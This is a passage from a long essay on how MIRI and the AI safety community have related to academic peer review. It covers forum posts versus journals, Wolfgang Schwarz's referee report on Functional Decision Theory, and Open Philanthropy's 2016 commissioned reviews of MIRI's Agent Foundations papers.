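Another commenter thought unknown authors could get attention by writing to specialists directly, and cited Srinivasa Ramanujan, a self-taught Indian mathematician who, by this account, contacted only three mathematicians before one recognised his talent. Someone else asked how many people like Ramanujan had given up before they reached the right person. Nobody could say. A mathematician can also judge a page of formulas much faster than a philosopher can judge a theory that depends on forty blog posts.

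Several people in these discussions said that academics take an idea more seriously, and find it easier to cite, once it has appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, even if they first read it elsewhere. One of them thought the institute needed to publish each idea in a journal only once, because academics would then pass it on themselves.

### Who should do the translating

Yudkowsky answered in March 2011 that philosophers were not the audience, so the institute did not need to write in their language. This is a fair reply to a complaint about style, but it does not address the objections, since an AI built to follow CEV would face Sobel's problems whether or not any philosopher had read the report.

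Yudkowsky was just as strict about what he read. He proposed ignoring anything written for other philosophers, and said he would reject out of hand any work that did not assume "analytic naturalism", roughly the view that moral claims can be restated as claims about the natural world. He reasoned that nobody could turn anything else into a computer program. Muehlhauser wanted to reach academics, but still expected most of the papers he had to read to be useless. Both groups used quick tests to avoid reading each other, and some of the tests were reasonable. But the institute wanted to change academics' minds, or at least recruit some of them, while most academics wanted nothing from the institute, so its writers had more reason to make the first effort.

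Vance preferred a well-organised blog post with citations to a journal paper. Such a post would avoid the private vocabulary and long chains of links, and anyone could read it for free. It would not reach readers who filtered by peer review, but she thought few of them were worth pursuing. The main obstacle was the effort, which Muehlhauser thought she underestimated. Another participant thought the effort would be good discipline for Yudkowsky, and that making even the institute's leading writer show his work and credit his sources would set an example.

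Writing clearly may take one writer a long time, yet little compared with the time it saves readers. The scholarly paper assumed earlier takes four and a half months, or about 780 hours of full-time work. If a clear text saves each reader five hours of decoding terms and following links, the hours saved match the hours spent writing after about 160 readers. In practice, most outsiders would stop reading rather than spend the five hours, and the author would never learn how many.

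Muehlhauser hoped to spread the effort further with a scholarly wiki on AI risk. Its writers would explain each topic once, with references, and the institute could combine several articles into a paper or split a paper into articles. The wiki would also have helped with the tangle of links, because writers could update an article when their views changed, while a series of old posts usually stays as it was.

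### Outsiders and forum posts since 2023

Machine learning researchers now read a great deal of unreviewed work. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer for its late 2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that by the time of a conference, people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter. But most of those papers are preprints in a standard format, and forum posts still have a different reputation. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote on LessWrong that some established academics place its users at "the peak of 'mount stupid'", where people know little but feel sure of a lot.

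Krueger also listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at machine learning conferences: they did not know how to write such papers, they were too busy, and they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The first two closely match what Yudkowsky said about the institute in 2011. The third is more worrying, because people who think this way have no reason to notice when an outsider cannot follow them.

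Skipping the literature search has had similar effects in newer work. According to Transformer, language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their answers, ignore mainstream venues and "rediscover" existing methods. Transformer had no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the field under criticism.

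Formal literature reviews often miss forum posts. An academic who had spent several years summarising evidence for governments and companies wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the resulting reports relied on academic databases, largely left out unpublished work and never used a forum post. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) took a similar approach. It searched two databases, added papers by following references from eleven influential ones, and reduced 2,783 candidates to 383. It lists the absence of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum among its limitations.

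Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that most safety research deals with practical faults in existing systems, such as errors caused by noisy data, and they argue against treating the field as mainly about human extinction. They may be right about the literature they reviewed, but their search left out forums where people who worry about extinction have often written. A government that relied on such a review would see little of those people's argument.

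*Whose Safety?* (2026) gives a similar picture of more recent work. It covers 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, of which 97.1 per cent appeared at venues for machine learning or language processing and only 63 at three venues for AI ethics. Nearly three quarters of the papers concern interpretability, attacks that test a model's safeguards, or training methods. The catastrophic risks the field discusses in public are almost absent. The count would miss most philosophy journals, where some of the arguments about those risks have appeared, but it suggests that safety researchers submit their experiments for peer review much more often than their reasons for fearing a catastrophe.

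When academics do cite forum posts, the citations can be inaccurate. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of how rarely researchers in the two fields write papers together, cites a post on misalignment but lists the Alignment Forum as the author instead of the person who wrote it. Readers can still find the post, but the writer gets no credit in a citation index.

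In June 2023, David Thorstad, a philosopher who writes critically about effective altruism, made the broadest case against unreviewed research. He argued that forum comments cannot replace referees, because the comments are made after publication, rarely come from leading specialists and give nobody the power to demand changes. Reviewers who sign their names also have reason to be polite, especially if the author's organisation is paying them. He said most scholars therefore judge the movement's work unlikely to be worth reading, and ignore it.

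To support this last claim, Thorstad wrote that almost any faculty member at a leading university would agree, and he quoted a published critique of research by Conjecture, an AI safety company. He also cited a survey in which 93 per cent of researchers disagreed that peer review was unnecessary, but people can value review and still read preprints. In *Epistemics Part 1*, which introduces the series, he granted that blogs and podcasts are accessible and that his own blog, where he made this case, is largely unvetted. He estimated that one of his posts took about four hours and one of his papers about four months.

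Writing papers does not remove every reason for distrust. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers for signs of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its main result. The sample is very small and only one person judged it, though even the upper end of the margin of error puts the share of papers citing such checks at only 28 per cent.

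In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums, careers advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions, and argued that community-building and research reinforce each other. Outsiders should therefore be careful about counting agreement among its members as independent support. This does not show that the community's claims are wrong, since older academic fields also train their own members and give them prizes.

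People inside the field rely on knowing each other much as academics rely on journals. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that he had to vet an applicant he did not know, whereas someone he already knew was "just so much easier". To join the Alignment Forum, people have to earn the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in alignment is not enough.

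Academic writing can be just as hard for LessWrong readers to read. When someone posted the abstract and introduction of Ahmed's paper there, one reader complained about the large blocks of text and could not find the main point. The person who posted it apologised for the confusion and said the paper was not theirs.

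## What happened when the work went to referees

From 2011 the Singularity Institute sent some of its work to referees, and a few of the outcomes are unusually well documented. A philosopher published his referee report on a paper that a journal had rejected, and a grant-maker published most of the reviews it had commissioned. Readers can therefore compare what the referees noticed with what the institute's own readers had noticed.

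### The turn to refereed papers

Muehlhauser had purposes for the papers besides reaching busy readers and making the staff write clearly. The papers saved the staff from explaining the argument to each interested person in conversation. They also gave the institute credibility with people it cared about and showed that it could do serious research. He pointed out that "We wrote some blog posts this month" would not persuade most people of that.

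All of these purposes concern communication rather than producing original research. A paper could therefore do most of what he wanted even if the authors learned nothing from its referees.

The referees of his own two chapters for the scholarly collection *Singularity Hypotheses* did help him improve them. But he did not say what they said, so it is unclear whether LessWrong readers had already made the same points.

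Open Philanthropy recounts that in 2013 the institute, now called MIRI, moved from publicising the problem to technical research, mostly on a highly theoretical programme called Agent Foundations. Its papers now reported original results, often with proofs that a referee could check. Many first appeared as technical reports. According to MIRI's version log, for example, "The Value Learning Problem" was a technical report from January 2015 that Soares edited in 2016 and presented at a conference workshop. It was reprinted in a book in 2018.

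### Newcomb's problem and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky has engaged philosophers most directly on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. He sketched his "timeless decision theory" on LessWrong in 2009 and described it at length in a 2010 technical report. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presented a successor, FDT.

The standard introduction to these theories is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers a player two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and a closed one. She has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the player to take both. If she is right 99 per cent of the time, players who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and players who take both get $11,000.

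Causal decision theory (CDT), which many philosophers accept, still recommends taking both boxes. The predictor has already either filled the closed box or left it empty, and the player can't change that now, so taking both always yields $1,000 more. CDT's main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), recommends the action that would be the best news about how things stand. Taking only the closed box would be very good news, so EDT recommends that.

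FDT also recommends taking one box, but for a different reason. Two calculators show the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor who forecasts a choice by working through the player's way of deciding does the same calculation as the player. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say an agent should ask which result of that calculation would have the best consequences, given that everyone who performs it gets the same result.

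The theories differ more sharply if both boxes are transparent. When a player can see the million, CDT and EDT both recommend taking the extra thousand as well. FDT recommends leaving it, because players whose reasoning leads them to take both boxes would mostly have found the large box empty.

### The referee's report

Yudkowsky and Soares submitted their paper to a philosophy journal. One of the referees, Wolfgang Schwarz, published part of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 post on his blog. Schwarz works on decision theory and admired many of Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts, but had always struggled with Yudkowsky's writing on this subject. He recommended major revisions. The paper had already been through one round, so the editors rejected it.

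Schwarz thought the theory gave "insane recommendations", but said this was not why he had advised against publishing the paper as it stood, since he was rarely convinced by papers he read in journals. He asked whether the paper made a significant point, was clear, was correctly placed in the literature and supported its claims with coherent arguments. In his view, it met only the first standard. His account is evidence against Vance's claim that academia selects for conformity, but it is one referee's description of his own motives, and a referee who dislikes a theory may be less patient with unclear passages.

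Schwarz's first complaint was that the paper alternated between two questions. Suppose a player sees that the large box is empty. Most English speakers would say that she would get nothing if she took only that box, but Yudkowsky and Soares often wrote as if she would get a million. Elsewhere they asked what would happen if FDT *recommended* taking one box, which could have a different answer. Muehlhauser had found much the same fault in the CEV report, which used "extrapolation" for two separate ideas. Schwarz suggested keeping only the question about FDT's recommendation, and listed the passages that would need to change.

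He also objected to the reasoning that this question requires:

1. An agent using FDT has to suppose that its decision function gives a particular output, including outputs that it does not in fact give.
2. What a mathematical function gives for a particular input is a matter of mathematics, so supposing a different output is like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5.
3. Mathematicians do reason from false suppositions, for example when they suppose that there is a largest prime number in order to disprove it. They accept whatever follows, even a contradiction.
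4. Anything at all follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two implies that the large box would be empty, that it would contain a million and that it would contain a round square.
5. Without some other way of reasoning about impossible cases, FDT therefore cannot tell the agent which choice is better.

Schwarz acknowledged that Yudkowsky and Soares had already described this problem as FDT's main open question. Soares had explained why they thought it worth solving in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). If two copies of an AI program face the same choice, it seems right for each to reason that the other will choose the same way. Stating this precisely requires assigning probabilities to statements about what the shared program outputs, even though at least one of those statements is logically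 impossible. MIRI was working on how to assign such probabilities.

This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it does not answer the objection. Someone who has not worked out a distant digit of pi can sensibly give each possible value a probability of 10 per cent. It is harder to suppose that a digit they already know is different, and Schwarz knew of no good model for doing so.

Defenders have also replied that CDT has the same difficulty, because it tells agents to imagine acting differently while their decision function stays the same. Schwarz rejected the paper's version of this argument in his report. He said that when he imagines taking one box, he also imagines his decision function recommending it, which is not impossible. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum later quoted this part of the published report in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*.

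Other faults took a specialist to find. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that they could easily adapt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives CDT from more basic rules about rational preference. Schwarz argued that FDT violates the first two conditions in the statement of that theorem. He also noted that they had not mentioned two earlier proposals that closely resemble FDT, one by Justin Fisher and one in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*. LessWrong readers had by then been discussing Yudkowsky's approach for about nine years, but those discussions had not led to a citation of either proposal.

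### What other readers saw

In the blog post, Schwarz also gave his reasons for disagreeing with FDT, which drew more replies than his criticisms of the paper. In his main example, someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Schwarz thought they should obviously pay, but under FDT they should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. He asked how that could matter to someone already being blackmailed.

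In 2022 a commenter objected that FDT does not always refuse. If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, whether FDT refuses depends on how often she makes them and how much she demands. Suppose ruin costs $100,000, and the error rate is both the share of refusers she blackmails and the share of payers she leaves alone.

| Demand | Error rate | Average loss for people who pay | Average loss for people who refuse | FDT's advice |
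|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 in 100 | $0.99 | $1,000 | Pay |
| $1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1.00 | $0.10 | Refuse |
| $50,000 | 1 in 100 | $49,500 | $1,000 | Refuse |

CDT recommends paying in all three cases once the threat has arrived. If the demand is $1, FDT refuses only if the blackmailer wrongly approaches fewer than about one refuser in 100,000. Schwarz had described the blackmailer as extremely reliable, and he replied that some such case exists, so his example still works. But the commenter had shown that it requires a blackmailer far more accurate than any real one, which makes FDT look less foolish than it did in the post.

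A LessWrong user called dxu had given a more radical reply in January 2019. The user argued that if the blackmailer predicts what a person will do by imagining that person being blackmailed, the person making the decision might exist only in the blackmailer's imagination, and that refusing makes this more likely. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that no choice of his could make him merely hypothetical. He saw no argument in dxu's comment for treating this possibility as relevant to a rational choice.

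Schwarz learned of dxu's reply only in May 2020, when a reader of his blog told him. People on LessWrong had been discussing his report without him. In the comments on a LessWrong post linking to the report, *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, one reader mentioned "his confusion about the theory" and chose not to comment on his blog. A journal would at least have passed the authors' answers back to the referee. Schwarz told the 2022 commenter that the "hubris" of FDT's defenders was one reason philosophers had not taken up the theory.

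The most original contribution came from a commenter who signed as D and did not support FDT. Schwarz had written that situations like Newcomb's problem practically never arise in reality. D described an aircraft with three identical autopilots that decide by majority vote, and Schwarz simplified the case to three human pilots. A pilot's vote matters only when the other two disagree, which means that something has gone wrong and the plane should land early. Under CDT, it therefore seems that each pilot should vote to land early, so all three do, even on a normal flight. Schwarz admitted that he found this perplexing at first glance and that such a case would be relatively easy to set up. D, an anonymous reader with no academic standing, had weakened one of a specialist's claims without being asked to review anything.

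### A second paper on the same theory

A different paper about FDT had more success. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), a 30-page defence of the theory, appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*. Muehlhauser had listed that journal in 2011 as somewhere to try after several successes elsewhere.

The title refers to an existing philosophical puzzle. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow and considers fleeing to Aleppo. Death goes wherever his appointment book says, and the book reliably predicts where each person will be. Death is probably waiting in whichever city the man settles on, so under CDT the other city always looks safer, and he can never settle on a choice. Levinstein and Soares added new counterexamples to both CDT and EDT, then presented FDT as solving all of them.

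The journal did not publish its referees' reports, so we can only infer the reasons for its decision. One obvious difference is that Ben Levinstein is an academic philosopher. Muehlhauser had advised people with important ideas and no patience for scholarship to find a co-author who enjoys it, and this paper is a fairly good example. Counterexamples are also a familiar way to begin a philosophy paper, because a reader can find them interesting without accepting the new theory.

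Luck may also have played a part. Schwarz complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had relied on a relative of the Damascus puzzle. He thought most defenders of CDT would deny that the theory gets such cases wrong, and he might well have made the same complaint if he had refereed the second paper. It is unclear what that paper's referees found or missed. MIRI had posted a version in 2017, so preprint readers had the argument about three years before it was in print.

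Acceptance by a leading journal does not mean that philosophers accept the theory. The philosopher William MacAskill read a revised version of the paper before publication. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, he wrote that many rationalists took FDT very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not and had said little about it in public. He posted his own criticisms partly to fill that gap. A commenter had once told Muehlhauser that public criticism should be the main purpose of publishing, but journals had provided little of it.

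### Open Philanthropy's reviewers

In 2016, four years after Karnofsky's critique, his new organisation, Open Philanthropy, considered a large grant to MIRI. Staff at Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research hard to judge, so they organised something close to peer review. MIRI chose five recent results that it thought noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour the work of newer staff and wanted to avoid papers written with Paul Christiano, one of its own technical advisers.

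Four of the results concerned logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about facts that someone could in principle work out, such as a distant digit of pi. The fifth concerned how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself. Two of the four technical advisers reviewed each of the four written papers. The four advisers included Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, who had written one of the Singularity Institute's five early peer-reviewed publications and now worked for Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the whole research programme.

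Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes both the review questions and the answers. The outside reviewers had to say what was new in a paper, whether its reasoning was sound, whether it used the right earlier work, and how long someone else would need to produce something similar. The advisers had to say whether the paper addressed a real obstacle to safe AI and how it compared with other safety research.

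Before any reviews came in, Soares had estimated how likely an outside reviewer was to rate each paper as good.

| Paper | Soares's estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 10% | Strongly positive, from one outside reviewer |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | Sound, but not very interesting |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | 8% | Gaps in the main proof and little that was new |
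| "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft | 25% | Very mixed |

The fifth result, on "logical induction", was still confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

HOL is a formal language in which computers check proofs. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had used it to build a system that can reason about a proof checker that reasons about another proof checker, and so on to any chosen depth. The outside reviewer thought only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project, and found the paper exceptionally well written, but noted that they had not tried the system on any real self-updating software. The paper was the only one of the three publicly reviewed papers that had already appeared in refereed conference proceedings, and Kumar had worked on the earlier research it extended. The two papers that specialists liked best, this one and "Cheating Death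 in Damascus", each had a specialist as co-author, but two papers are too few to establish a pattern.

The paper on delays studied a forecaster who learns from results that arrive later and later. One outside reviewer found several gaps in the proof of a lemma that the main theorem depended on. For example, the proof used a bound that holds only for a number fixed in advance, but applied it to a number that depended on chance. The reviewer concluded that nobody could be sure the theorem was correct, though it was probably repairable. The reviewer also listed relevant papers that the authors had missed, and said they had misdescribed another.

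Soares had written beforehand that he would be quite surprised if reviewers said the result was incorrect. He now conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". His colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications, and MIRI added them to the online version. The preprint had been public since April, but the proof was tightened only after a paid reviewer pointed out the gap. The gap isn't mentioned in either of the other two published reviews, although one reviewer complained of hand-waving. This is consistent with the experiments on planted errors, in which most referees missed most of the mistakes.

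The reviewer who found the gap also asked why the paper did not use a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. According to Soares, the reviewer had missed that the paper's third section describes a case designed to show that this method fails. The two outside reviewers disagreed about how hard the main results were to derive. One thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two, while the other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof.

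### Whether the reviewers saw the point

Most reviewers could not see why the work mattered for AI safety. One described the authors as "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities" after looking at two or three other MIRI papers, which the reviewer admitted to not having read carefully. The same reviewer asked why anyone should want the particular properties proved in "Inductive Coherence" and pointed out that its algorithm would take impractically long to run.

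Soares agreed that neither this paper nor the one on delays was very compelling alone, but he was interested in them together. Each described a sensible way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, one by respecting logical relations between claims and the other by learning from patterns. The obvious methods for the two were incompatible, and MIRI's attempts to combine them had led to logical induction. The outside reviewers judged each paper separately, so they had little chance of noticing this connection.

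MIRI had explained the connection in a blog post. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers read it and agreed that the conflict between the two approaches was perhaps the more interesting part, but complained that the paper itself did not even suggest that it was about safety. Readers could check the proof in the paper, but had to read the blog to learn why MIRI cared about the result. Muehlhauser had hoped that papers would make the institute's case clearer, but MIRI had made its mathematics suitable for referees partly by leaving that case out of these papers.

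### What Open Philanthropy concluded

Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers generally found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive, with the HOL paper as the main exception. Its advisers thought an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce roughly the same output in one to three years, and they expected a supervised student to do much better. Open Philanthropy also thought, more tentatively, that the research had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other work it might fund. Christiano, who had thought about such problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about its potential.

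Open Philanthropy therefore gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had been considering. It gave that much mostly for reasons unrelated to the papers. MIRI had been early to describe the problem of giving AI the right goals and had inspired other researchers, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review. But Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI's way of communicating had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. MIRI (2016) announced the grant on 6 September.

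Soares called the reviews a very valuable record and agreed with many of the criticisms, including almost all of the harsher outside review of the paper on delays. He thought the remaining disagreement was about questions the referees had not been asked to settle. He expected safe AI to require a deep theoretical understanding of how the system reasons, and thought basic research could change what kind of AI people build first. Open Philanthropy's advisers were more doubtful about both.

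He also had some reason to think the sample was unfavourable. His list of MIRI's best results had included another paper, which solved a problem in game theory, and he gave it at least a 40 per cent chance of a good review. A refereed AI conference had accepted it, but it was not one of the five papers that Open Philanthropy reviewed.

Before the reviews began, Yudkowsky said he expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to be very simple, so that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He thought a difficult proof was more often a sign that MIRI was still confused. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress.

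If that prediction was right, the lukewarm reviews were weak evidence against the research. But it also left MIRI with no obvious way to show an outsider that it was succeeding, which was Karnofsky's complaint in 2012. The argument also applies only to judgments of importance. Reviewers who had never thought about AI safety could still find an unproved step or a missing reference, and they did. Soares hoped that MIRI's choice of problems would become easier to judge once it had a record of solving them or failing to solve them.

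Open Philanthropy renewed its support the following year, as it had said it might. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It also recalled that in 2016 it had been unconvinced by MIRI's approach and had found the quality of MIRI's research hard to evaluate.
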